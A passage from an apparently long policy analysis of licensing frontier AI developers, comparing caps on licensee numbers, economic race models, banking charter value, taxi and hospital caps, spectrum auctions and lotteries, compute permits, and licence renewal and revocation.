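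| All of the 2% comes from a common cause | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Competition raises each licensee's risk to 3% when there are ten | 9.6% | 26.3% |
| 2% risk per training run, with ten runs in total either way | 18.3% | 18.3% |

The common-cause rows are realistic because frontier developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff. If they all rely on the same flawed technique, they may all fail together, and removing half of them would help little. Amodei wrote that incidents like the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This suggests shared weaknesses, although developers could also have made similar mistakes independently.

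The last row matters if the licensees take over the work of the firms that the cap excludes. Five developers that each do two training runs have as many chances of an accident as ten that do one each. Similarly, a national cap doesn't limit the number of foreign developers, and five American licensees and five foreign developers with the same risk each still have a combined accident risk of 18.3%.

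Developers also differ in how careful they are. If nine developers each pose a 1% risk and one reckless developer poses a 10% risk, the combined risk is 17.8%. A cap of five that happened to include the reckless developer would lower it to 13.5%, while licensing only the other nine would lower it to 8.6%. A regulator that can tell good applicants from bad ones therefore gains more from strict criteria than from a cap. If it can't tell them apart, a cap is more useful, but the regulator can't ensure that the careful developers get the licences.

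### What the race models predict

The table's 3% row assumes that competition makes developers less careful, and there are several economic models of why it might. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. The larger μ is, the more the outcome depends on capability rather than on how much safety teams give up.

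In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. If μ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

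In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so extra teams raise the risk only by making the winner less careful. This argument for capping the number of licensees is separate from the argument that each extra team adds another chance of an accident.

Extra teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the formula for this case gives a risk of 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. With μ at 1, however, the risk rises from 56% for two teams to 72% for five. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that fewer teams are safer in most situations, and suggest encouraging teams to merge.

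*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model closer to today's industry. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable, uses 5% for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but going slower lets safety knowledge build up before the most dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them.

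With N developers, each one will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with N because each developer counts only its own share, 1/N, of the hazard it creates. The second term grows with N because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from. For three developers the sum is 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that bound all three, the delay would be justified at 0.25%, because no developer could gain on another.

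| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

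On these figures, a cap has to be very tight to reduce the risk much. Going from five developers to four makes no difference, because with either number, developers put all the compute they can into research. Going from three to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, but a rule that delayed every developer by a year would lower it by 28 points without excluding anyone.

The levels in the table are assumptions rather than forecasts. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's example and set κ so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on research. In a second version that starts from 25%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Gan also scales the hazard so that adding a developer does not by itself raise the chance of an accident. When he instead gives each developer a fixed hazard, developers may slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises with each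 developer added, from one to five.

Each new developer in Gan's model also brings its own compute. A cap might instead redistribute a fixed supply of chips among fewer firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines that case and also finds that fragmentation is dangerous, because when more firms share the same chips, they put more of the total into speed and less into safety. The prediction that fewer racers are safer therefore holds in both models, whether new developers add compute or split a fixed supply.

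The case for a cap may depend on other simplifications in the models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, point out that developers in the models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita and their colleagues make their decisions once and for all, whereas real developers watch one another and adjust. This could strengthen the case for a cap, since three companies can monitor each other more easily than twelve. But a small field can still race hard, because even with two licensees one can fall behind the other. In the two-player races of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people's unsafe choices depended on the state of the race and not on how risky those choices were.

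### Licences worth protecting

The remaining argument for a cap comes from banking, where economists call a licence's value to its holder "charter value". Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) studied large American banks after states and the federal government exposed them to more competition. Banks with less market power, which he measured by comparing their market value with their book value, held less capital and were more likely to default. Keeley argued that competition had made their charters less valuable, so they had less to lose by taking risks.

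Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, model a bank that behaves prudently if the extra profit from a gamble is smaller than the probability of failure times the value of its charter. Suppose that skipping a safety check would earn an AI developer $500 million and add one percentage point to its chance of losing its licence. By the same reasoning, the developer would do better to run the check if the licence were worth more than $50 billion. A cap on the number of licensees makes a licence more likely to be worth that much because it protects licensees' profits from newcomers.

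This is a weaker argument for AI than for banks. A failed bank loses its charter almost automatically, whereas an AI developer loses its licence only if the regulator discovers the violation and is willing to shut down one of perhaps three suppliers. Even a developer with a $50 billion licence to lose would not take full account of an accident that costs the public trillions. Economists also dispute the banking theory. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that banks with market power charge higher interest on loans, which pushes their borrowers into riskier projects. Hellmann and colleagues recommended capping the interest that banks pay depositors, alongside capital requirements, rather than limiting the number of banks.

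In Gan's model, multiplying every profit by ten would not change how developers behave, because the prize for winning would grow as fast as the value at stake in a catastrophe. Their behaviour depends on the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. If that share falls from 50% to 25%, the risk with three developers falls from 75% to 49%; if it rises to 75%, the risk rises to 81%. Charter value would therefore make licensees careful mainly if all of them could expect comfortable profits whoever led, an arrangement that would be hard to distinguish from a cartel.

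### What happened to taxis and hospitals

A cap gives each licence a scarcity value. New York City limited the number of taxis in 1937, when a medallion (the permit to operate one) cost about $10. The number stood at 11,787 from the 1940s until 1996 and had reached only about 13,600 by 2014, when medallions were selling for around $1 million. Passengers funded that value through their fares, and they also faced long waits. The original holders got most of the gain, while later buyers, many of them drivers who had borrowed the money, paid full price and depended on the cap to protect their investment.

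Owners therefore had good reason to defend the cap. When the state authorised up to 18,000 green taxis for areas that yellow cabs rarely served, medallion owners and lenders sued, but New York's highest court ruled against them in 2013. The cap stopped limiting competition because Uber and similar companies used cars with a different type of licence. By 2018 medallions were selling for less than $200,000, and hundreds of owners went bankrupt.

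Banning the sale of AI licences would only partly prevent this, since investors would include the licence's scarcity value in the developer's share price. Pension funds and employees who held shares would then lose money whenever Congress added a licensee. The taxi case also suggests that competitors may get around a cap. In AI, they might do so by training abroad or staying just below the compute threshold, but they would then escape the safety rules as well, which is a much more serious problem than an unlicensed taxi.

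American hospitals are a closer parallel, because officials try to judge how many providers the public needs. Under certificate-of-need laws, a company must show that an area needs a new hospital or service before opening one. New York passed the first such law in 1964. Congress, hoping to control costs, pressed the other states to follow in 1974 but repealed its requirement in 1986. About 35 states still have some version, and many of them let existing hospitals object to a newcomer's application.

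*Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care* (Stratmann and Koopman, 2016) found about 30% fewer hospitals per person in states with certificate-of-need laws. That is a correlation, and the paper's publisher, the Mercatus Center, generally favours deregulation. But *Does Removing Certificate-of-Need Regulations Lead to a Surge in Health Care Spending?* (Conover and Sloan, 1998) found no such surge in states that repealed the laws, so they probably did little to restrain spending, which was their original purpose.

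The evidence on safety is more mixed, and more relevant to AI. Surgeons tend to get better with practice, so a few busy hospitals might be safer than many quiet ones. In a study of Medicare patients who had heart bypass surgery, Mary Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2002) found that hospitals in states without certificate-of-need laws each did about half as many of these operations, and that their patients had roughly 20% higher odds of dying. Verdi DiSesa and colleagues (*Circulation*, 2006) used a different database and found larger surgical programmes in states with the laws but no difference in deaths. AI developers may likewise learn from each training run, but it is unclear whether limiting the number of providers saves lives even in surgery, where researchers can count thousands of deaths.

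An AI regulator would have far less evidence for choosing a number. Under the accident formula, the nth licensee adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the total risk. If each licensee has a 2% chance of an accident, the third adds 1.9 percentage points and the tenth adds 1.7. The added risk hardly changes, so the formula alone gives no reason to stop at three or at ten. The right number depends on the size of the risk and on how quickly the benefits of another competitor shrink, which nobody has measured for frontier AI. The estimates of the probability of catastrophe that Gan cites range from survey medians of 5–10% to the 75% in his main example, although they do not all describe the same event. Licensees would resist an increase if the regulator set the number too low, and it would have to take somebody's licence away if it set the number too high.

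### Capping compute instead

A government could also limit the total compute used for frontier training without limiting the number of developers. A yearly ceiling of 10^28 FLOP, for example, would allow 100 training runs of 10^26 FLOP or ten of 10^27. A newcomer could enter by obtaining part of the total, perhaps by buying permits from the government or another developer. But if a competitive model takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same ceiling would allow only two such runs, so at most two developers could train one each year. Better algorithms would loosen the limit by getting more capability out of the same compute, so the government would have to keep lowering the ceiling to hold the pace of progress steady.

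A cap on the number of firms does not limit the pace of AI development, because the licensees can buy the chips that excluded developers would have used. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner. When there are few firms, extra resources can also reduce the risk of disaster because they leave more for safety work, but above a critical number of firms they increase it. This is why Dziuda would limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. It also means a tight cap on firms and a tight cap on compute could work against each other.

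The AI Futures Project's proposals regulate each developer's behaviour instead. One would limit the risk each company poses, as estimated by outside assessors, to 1% a month, for example. If every company were at that limit, the combined risk over 18 months would be about 42% with three companies and about 66% with six. To keep the combined risk constant when the number of companies doubled, the regulator would have to halve each company's limit. Incumbents would then have a reason to oppose every new entrant, even though the law did not cap the number of companies.

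Another proposal would require each developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. The AI Futures Project likes compute rules partly because they apply equally to every company, so a government cannot easily use them to punish one it dislikes. But a start-up training its first model has no customers to serve, so it would need a temporary exemption, perhaps as part of a provisional licence.

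## How licences could be allocated: grandfathering, hearings, lotteries and auctions

A government that limits the number of frontier developers, or the compute they may use, has to decide who gets the licences. There are four usual methods. Under grandfathering, firms get licences because they were already active when the rules began. In a comparative hearing, rival applicants argue their cases and officials choose between them. In a lottery, the authority draws names from the eligible applicants. In an auction, it sells licences to the highest bidders. The United States has used a version of each for radio spectrum, the frequencies that broadcasters and mobile networks need, so spectrum is probably the best single case for comparing them.

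### Grandfathering

Grandfathering favours firms that started early. Until 1927, American radio worked roughly this way, and the first station to use a frequency had the right to it. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, thinks this rule suited a new field for which Congress had not yet written a proper law. A milder preference for incumbents survived into the 1980s, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) planned two cellular telephone licences for each local market and kept one for telephone companies that already served the area. According to the FCC, where several companies qualified, they often settled among themselves and submitted a single application, so nobody competed for the licence.

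For AI, grandfathering would be quick, and the government would not have to shut down services that hundreds of millions of people use. It would also give incumbents a reason to support the law. But if the government gave every licence in a capped scheme to existing developers, no newcomer could enter, and the incumbents would get the scarcity value of the licences without paying for it.

If Congress announced that any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP by next January would get a licence, companies just below that level would rush to train one, probably with less care than usual. A cut-off date before the announcement would avoid this.

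Governments can grandfather quantities as well as licences. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes how some pollution schemes give each company allowances equal to a fixed fraction of its past emissions. If a regulator did the same for training compute and set the fraction at 90%, a developer that used 10^27 FLOP last year would get an allowance of 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and a start-up that used none would get none.

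### Hearings

From 1927, US regulators gave each licence to the applicant who would best serve the "public interest". Licensees paid no money for their licences but made commitments about their service. Bazelon, Beider and Moore, in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a Congressional Budget Office study of April 1997, point out that this standard could not separate applicants of equal merit. Small differences then decided who got valuable licences. In RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*, a trade-press history, the industry veteran Jim Dwyer recalls stories of markets decided by a single cell site. Appeals delayed some markets until well into the 1990s. Applicants also spent heavily on lawyers, engineers and lobbying, spending that the FCC later described as "largely socially unproductive".

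Hearings lasted for decades despite these faults. Hazlett argues this was partly because choosing licensees let regulators influence programmes, even though the US Constitution limited their power to regulate content directly. A government that chose AI developers through hearings could put similar pressure on what chatbots tell users, without writing a rule about it.

Hearings were also slow. The FCC (1999) told Congress that they took 720 days on average, compared with 412 for lotteries and 233 for auctions. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute devoted to frontier models doubles every six months. At that rate, compute would grow about fifteenfold during an average hearing, nearly fivefold during a lottery and about 2.4-fold during an auction. An applicant's training plan would be badly out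 of date by the end of a hearing.

Nevertheless, a hearing lets officials compare applicants' safety directly, which a lottery or a plain auction does not. This is useful when one applicant is clearly more careful than another, but much less so when officials must choose between the fourth-best and fifth-best of several competent developers, as a cap of four would require.

### Lotteries

In 1981 Congress let the FCC use lotteries because the agency had more than 1,400 cellular licences to allocate, two in each of 734 markets. The FCC held hearings for the first 30 markets and used lotteries for most of the rest between 1984 and 1989. Commissioner James Quello objected that his colleagues were ignoring real differences between applicants in their "zeal to implement the lottery process" (Quello (1984), in *Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello Dissenting in Part*).

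Applicants were supposed to show that they had the money and skill to run a telephone network. Firms known as application mills produced the paperwork for them, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications. Hazlett reports that applicants probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion. Bazelon and colleagues note that some winners made tens of millions of dollars by chance. Winners could resell their licences, and Penn State's *FCC Spectrum Auction Data* quotes the economist Paul Milgrom as saying that this encouraged thousands of people to apply. Resale therefore determined who ran the networks in the end, but later than an auction would have, and the money went to lucky applicants instead of the Treasury.

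A lottery helps qualified newcomers because reputation and wealth don't affect their chances. If 12 developers, including four incumbents, qualify for four licences, each has a one-in-three chance of getting one. But there is also a 14% chance that no incumbent gets a licence. A government is unlikely to risk closing every leading AI company in the country by a draw, so a lottery is more plausible for allocating one or two additional licences.

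Strict entry criteria would keep out the application mills, but losing applicants would have wasted the money they spent to qualify. If each of the 12 developers spent $100 million, the eight losers would have spent $800 million between them. The regulator could reduce this waste by drawing names first and then examining applicants in the order drawn until it had awarded all the licences. It would need a refundable deposit to discourage applicants who did not intend to build anything.

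### The spectrum auctions

The law student Leo Herzel proposed spectrum auctions in 1951, and the economist Ronald Coase argued for them again in 1959. Congress authorised them only in 1993. In July 1994 the FCC auctioned ten nationwide paging licences for a total of $617 million, after 47 rounds of bidding over five days. By April 1996 total winning bids had passed $20 billion, although some bidders never paid.

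The FCC kept bidding open on all the licences in a sale until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any of them. This let companies assemble combinations, such as neighbouring regions, with less risk of winning only part of the network they wanted. The FCC also asked bidders for only basic information and a deposit at the start, then required full applications only from the winners. An AI regulator could do the same to spare losing bidders much of the paperwork, but it would have to be ready to reject a winner that failed the safety review.

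The average of 233 days leaves out some of the preparation. In the same report, the FCC said it normally took a year and a half to two years to get from the first proposal of rules to the end of an auction. Even so, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found auctions quicker and cheaper than hearings and lotteries, with little or no harm to prices or competition. Its evidence on whether small businesses could enter was less clear. The FCC also reported that the average monthly mobile bill fell from $61 in 1993 to $39 in 1998, but this was surely due in part to the many more licences it had issued, which it could have done without auctions.

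An auction favours the applicant that expects the largest profit from the licence, which is not always the one a government would want to build frontier AI. Suppose two developers each expect to earn 100 before safety costs. One plans to spend 20 on safety and the other 5, so the careful developer can bid up to 80 and the careless one up to 95. The government can remove this advantage only by enforcing the same precautions for both. Bidders who overestimate a licence's value also tend to win, and in AI these may be the people who think least about what could go wrong.

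### When an incumbent outbids an entrant

An incumbent may want an extra licence it never intends to use, because buying it keeps a competitor out. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explain the logic in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), which is about patents but applies equally to licences. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but each firm will earn 35 if a rival gets the one new licence on sale. The monopolist will pay up to 65 (100 minus 35) to prevent this, while the rival will pay at most 35. The monopolist therefore gets the licence for just over 35, and its customers continue to pay monopoly prices.

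The result holds whenever a monopolist earns more than the two competitors would together. This is usually true when the competitors sell similar products, because competition passes some of the profit to customers. The result can fail if the entrant's product is much better or very different.

The entrant's chances improve when there are several incumbents. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu have studied auctions in which each bidder cares about who else wins. Suppose four incumbents earn 20 each, or 14 each if a fifth firm joins them. Each incumbent will pay at most 6 to keep the entrant out, and the entrant will pay up to 14 to get in, so the entrant wins. Together the incumbents lose 24, more than the entrant gains, but each would rather another incumbent paid to block the entrant.

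Both examples assume that bidders know these profits and can raise the money, that incumbents may buy a licence and leave it idle, and that an entrant has no other way into the market. Small changes can reverse the results:

| Situation | Most an incumbent would pay | Most an entrant would pay | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monopolist | 65 | 35 | Monopolist |
| The entrant has a better product and would earn 70 | 65 | 70 | Entrant |
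| The government sells two new licences to separate entrants | 65 for both | 35 for either | Entrants |
| Four incumbents | 6 | 14 | Entrant |
| The four incumbents bid together | 24 | 14 | Incumbents |
| The entrant would cost one incumbent 15 and the others little | 15 | 14 | That incumbent |
| The licence would also add 10 to an incumbent's own profit | 16 | 14 | Incumbent |

In the row with two new licences, the monopolist would have to outbid an entrant for each one. That would cost 70, more than the 65 it would save. However, Heidrun Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu found in *License Auctions and Market Structure* (2006) that selling more licences does not always make a market more competitive, because the number on sale also affects how much each incumbent relies on the others to block entrants.

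Frontier AI has several leading developers, so it is closer to the case of four incumbents than to monopoly. An entrant might therefore win an extra training licence if the incumbents bid separately. The last row is a warning about permits for *compute*, however, because more compute lets a developer train a larger model, while a second training licence would only help it block rivals. Incumbents would also bid much more in the first auction of a capped scheme, because a company that failed to win a licence would lose its whole frontier business.

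The regulator could make blocking harder by forbidding anyone to hold two licences, cancelling licences that the holder does not use, and banning joint bids by incumbents. These rules don't help an entrant for which a licence is worth less because it still has to build data centres and find customers. Governments have tried to help such entrants with reserved licences and discounts.

### The reserved licence in Britain

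In 2000 the British government auctioned five licences for third-generation (3G) mobile services. The country had four mobile networks and each bidder could win only one licence, so at least one would go to a newcomer. The government also reserved one of the larger licences for a newcomer, which ensured that the newcomer would get plenty of spectrum.

Nine newcomers and the four incumbents bid, and the auction raised about £22.5 billion. A bidder backed by Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate, won the reserved licence for £4.4 billion, a price pushed up by competition from the other eight newcomers. The resulting network, Three, opened in 2003 and lost money for years, but it remained an independent competitor until it merged with Vodafone's British business in 2025.

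This is a success by the standards of such schemes, but Hutchison was not new to the business. It had created Orange, one of the four incumbents, and sold it only the year before. A reserved AI licence could likewise go to a rich technology company that did not yet have a frontier model. If the government wanted a start-up or a university to win, it would have to define the eligible class more narrowly and probably help the winner with its costs.

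The Netherlands, which had five incumbents, sold five 3G licences a few months later and reserved none for a newcomer. Paul Klemperer, an economist who advised the British government, argued in *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (2002) that strong newcomers saw little chance of winning, so most stayed away or partnered with incumbents. The incumbents won all five licences, and revenue per person was about a quarter of Britain's.

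Winning a licence doesn't guarantee that a company will enter the market, either. In Germany, two newcomers each paid more than €8 billion for 3G licences in 2000, and both abandoned their plans within about three years.

### The C block and NextWave

The US tried harder to help newcomers. The FCC limited bidding by existing cellular companies in some markets to encourage competition in mobile telephone services. Congress also required it to ensure that "designated entities", which included small businesses and firms owned by women or minorities, won some of the licences. The FCC therefore gave these firms discounts known as bidding credits. With a 25% credit, a company that bids $100 million pays $75 million. RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* reports that 484 of the first 608 winners were designated entities. That figure doesn't reflect the size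 of their licences or show whether they went on to build networks.

The FCC reserved a set of mobile licences, the C block, for designated entities. These bidders were competing with other small firms that qualified for the same credits, so they bid prices up and cancelled out the discount. The FCC also let winners pay in instalments over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. Winning bids totalled $10.2 billion, or $1.35 per person per megahertz of spectrum, against $0.51 for similar licences in an earlier sale that was open to large companies. This comparison overstates the gap, because Bazelon and colleagues did not adjust the C-block price for the cheap loans.

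Credit of this kind encourages reckless bids. Suppose a licence is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50. A bidder that has to pay cash will offer at most 100. One that can pay 10% now and walk away from the rest will offer up to about 136. At that price, it gains about 14 if the licence is worth 150 and loses only its deposit, also about 14, if the licence is worth 50. Two C-block winners defaulted immediately after the auction, and another, Pocket Communications, soon sought bankruptcy protection while owing $1.3 billion.

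The largest winner was NextWave, a new company that bid about $4.7 billion for 63 licences and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC declared the licences cancelled and in 2001 resold the spectrum for nearly $16 billion. In January 2003 the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that bankruptcy law barred the agency from cancelling the licences merely because NextWave had not paid for them. Most of the spectrum went unused for years, and NextWave later sold much of it to Cingular and Verizon Wireless, two of the country's largest mobile companies, even though the licensing policy was meant to bring in new competitors.

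An AI regulator that wanted to help entrants should therefore avoid selling licences on credit. It could give an entrant a grant for security costs, reserve a licence and charge little for it, or take a share of later revenue. If the price were low, the regulator would need another way to choose between eligible entrants, such as a lottery or a comparison of their safety plans. For some years, it should also place limits on selling the licence, or the company that holds it, to an incumbent.

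### Auctions that score safety

A government can hold an auction in which applicants compete on quality as well as price. Yeon-Koo Che analysed such auctions in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993), with weapons purchases as a main example. The buyer announces in advance how it will combine price and quality into one score, and the bidder with the best score wins.

Suppose one AI developer offers $900 million for a licence and earns 70 safety points, while another offers $600 million and earns 85. If each point counts for $10 million, the first developer wins by $1.6 billion to $1.45 billion. If each counts for $30 million, the second wins by $3.15 billion to $3 billion. The winner changes at $20 million a point, so the government has to decide what a point is worth before it sees the bids.

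Che found that a buyer trying to save money should give quality less weight than its true preferences imply, because this stops the firms that are best at quality from making large profits. A government selling AI licences should ignore that advice unless it badly needs the revenue. The public would bear most of the cost of an accident, and letting unusually safe developers make large profits would be a cheap way to avoid one.

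It is harder to say what the points would measure. A regulator can test weight security and shutdown procedures, but much of a score given before training would rest on plans and promises, as in the old radio hearings. Developers would also learn to improve whatever earned points. If assessors can measure safety only to within ten points, a five-point lead means very little, though a 15-point lead might reflect a real difference.

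A simpler method is to set a pass mark and then hold a price auction. Britain did this in 1991 for its regional commercial television licences, which would normally go to the highest bidder among the applicants that met a quality standard. The regulator rejected a bid of nearly £60 million a year for the south of England because it doubted that the company could afford it, and gave the licence to a rival that had offered about £36 million. A similar check might have stopped some of the C-block bids. In the Midlands, however, the incumbent faced no rival and kept its licence for £2,000 a year.

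A pass mark gives developers no reason to exceed the minimum. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein et al., 2024) proposes rewarding those that do. Each developer "bids" by spending money to make its model comply with the rules. This is an all-pay auction, because developers that lose cannot recover what they spent. Every model that reaches the minimum may go on sale. The regulator then pairs these models at random, and the better one in each pair earns a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

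Any number of developers can pass under this scheme, so it does not ration licences. It also starts from finished models, so it would suit a deployment licence better than a training licence. In the paper's experiments, it raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% over a plain minimum standard. The paper assumes that a single number can express compliance, that more spending always raises compliance, and that developers and the regulator test on the same kind of data. The first assumption is the most doubtful for frontier AI, because a high score for avoiding bias could hide a low score for preventing theft.

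The premium might help a few newcomers take part. Suppose compliance costs 30 and selling the model is worth 25 to a start-up. The start-up would stay out under a plain minimum standard, but it would enter for a premium worth 10 if it had more than an even chance of winning it. Its chances would be poor against a developer that could spend ten times as much, so the regulator would do better to pair companies of similar size.

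Bids can also help a government choose how many licences to issue. *Designing a Private Industry* (1994), by James Dana and Kathryn Spier, examines auctions in which the number of winners depends on the bids. With the profits from the monopoly example, a government could collect up to 100 for one licence or a total of 70 for two. Suppose competition is worth 50 to customers and the second licensee adds an expected accident cost of 10. Two licences are then worth 110 to the public (70 plus 50 minus 10), so the government should issue both. If the accident cost is 25, the total falls to 95, less than the 100 from one licence, and it should issue only one. The government could learn something about profits from the bids, but it would need another way to estimate the accident cost.

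### Tradable permits for compute

Some AI proposals would distribute computing capacity instead of licences. The best-known is "Plan A", which Thomas Larsen and colleagues recommend in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). Countries would cap their total production of computing hardware and robots, auction permits to build them, and let companies trade the permits freely. The state would pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, production could grow at most fourfold a year, and in the scenario a permit for one robot costs about $200,000 in 2032.

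These permits cover building hardware, not training a model. As with any tradable cap on compute, a start-up could enter by buying permits, but incumbents would bid against it because they could use the extra compute. Growiec and colleagues compare the scheme to a tax on hardware whose proceeds go to the public, and point out that ownership of the hardware would stay concentrated. A limit on how many permits one company could hold would help, as long as it also covered companies under common control.

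Séb Krier, a critic of the plan, objects that it creates "state-administered scarcity rents". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* predicts that there would be more companies at the frontier than today, mainly because the plan would also make developers publish their algorithms so that others could catch up. Krier doubts that this would achieve much, because algorithms have become relatively less important as developers have used more compute. If he is right, the price of permits would matter more to entrants than the published research.

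Bornstein and Bedi's scheme covers only inference, which means running finished models for users. They exclude training because they think a cap on all AI computing would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". Companies above a set level of computing would receive free yearly allowances, measured in units of power, which they could save or trade. Each company's allowance would be its output multiplied by a benchmark for efficient use of power and by an adjustment factor. Bornstein and Bedi hope small, efficient companies would earn money by selling allowances they did not need.

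That may be optimistic for a young company. If the regulator averaged output over the previous two years, as the paper says the EU does for emissions, allowances would lag behind growth. A company of benchmark efficiency that doubled its output every year would get only 37.5% of the allowances it needed and would have to buy the rest, possibly from a competitor, while one with steady output would get all it needed. A start-up below the threshold would need no allowances but would also have none to sell. The regulator could correct for the lag by giving fast-growing newcomers a higher adjustment factor. The paper allows the factor to vary between companies and suggests lowering it for those that behave monopolistically.

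## How a licence ends: expiry, renewal and revocation

How often a capped scheme has room for a newcomer depends on how long licences last, how easily holders can renew them, and whether the government is willing to revoke one.

### Expiry, sunset, suspension and revocation

A licence expires at the end of its term, even if the holder has done nothing wrong, and the holder can normally apply to renew it. In an open scheme, renewal is a check that the developer still meets the criteria, and no rival gains directly if the developer fails. In a capped scheme, expiry is the only opening the law gives newcomers on a known date.

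A sunset clause ends the whole licensing law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, ten years after passing it. Legislators also commonly renew such laws, as Congress did in 2012, 2018 and 2024 with Section 702, a foreign surveillance power enacted in 2008. A sunset clause would suit AI licensing, because nobody can be confident that a compute threshold written in 2027 will make sense in 2032. But the law would have to specify what happens after it expires. If the licence requirement lapsed, developers that the regulator had refused could start training the next day. If the licensing office lapsed while a ban on unlicensed training remained in another statute, nobody could get a licence.

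Suspension stops a licensee temporarily, and revocation ends its licence for good, usually as a penalty. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most US federal agencies, an agency must normally give a licensee written notice and a chance to comply before doing either. It can skip these steps if the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action. Under the same act, if a licensee applies for renewal on time, its licence for a continuing activity stays valid until the agency decides. Delays at an overworked AI regulator could therefore extend an incumbent's licence for months while a newcomer waited for its first.

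### Competing for the licence again

In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that a market with room for only one supplier need not have monopoly prices. A city could award the franchise to the company that offered customers the lowest price. If enough companies bid and did not collude, the winner's price would be close to its costs, and the city would not need a regulator to set prices. For AI, a government could ask for commitments on safety or public access as well as prices, and hold a new competition every few years.

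Oliver Williamson replied in 1976 that this works for simple goods but not for services that change over time and need large investments. A contract cannot cover everything that will happen in 15 years. If the contract is short, the incumbent enters the next competition with a network already built, trained staff and better knowledge of the costs. A challenger has to build a second network or buy the existing one, and the two companies will disagree about what the existing network is worth.

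Williamson's example was cable television in Oakland, California. The city awarded a franchise in 1970 to Focus Cable, which had offered basic service for $1.70 a month, about half the next-lowest bid. Construction cost more than expected and fell behind schedule, and Focus asked for easier terms. The city could have taken the franchise back, but that would have meant lawsuits, more delay and an admission that it had chosen badly. The city instead gave Focus much of what it asked for. Most subscribers also chose a more expensive package whose price had not been part of the bidding.

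An AI developer could win a licence in the same way, for example by promising to spend 25% of its compute on safety research, then asking the regulator to relax that commitment two years later. By then the regulator would have few good alternatives. Such a promise is worth much less if the regulator cannot measure whether the developer has kept it.

In research published in 1989, Mark Zupan found that American cable operators lost their franchises in only seven of 3,516 renewals, or about one in 500. The fear of losing may still have led incumbents to offer good terms. Zupan compared the terms of initial and renewed franchises and found little sign that operators were exploiting their position at renewal. The system may therefore have served customers reasonably well, even though it gave other companies almost no chance of replacing an incumbent.

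In British passenger rail, by contrast, incumbents lost franchises fairly often, mainly because they owned very little. Under the franchising system that began in the 1990s, separate companies owned the trains and leased them to whoever held the franchise, and most staff transferred to the new operator. AI is somewhere between the two cases. A new licensee could rent a data centre from the same cloud company that served the old one, but it could not easily take over the old licensee's models, algorithms or customers.

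### Renewal expectancy

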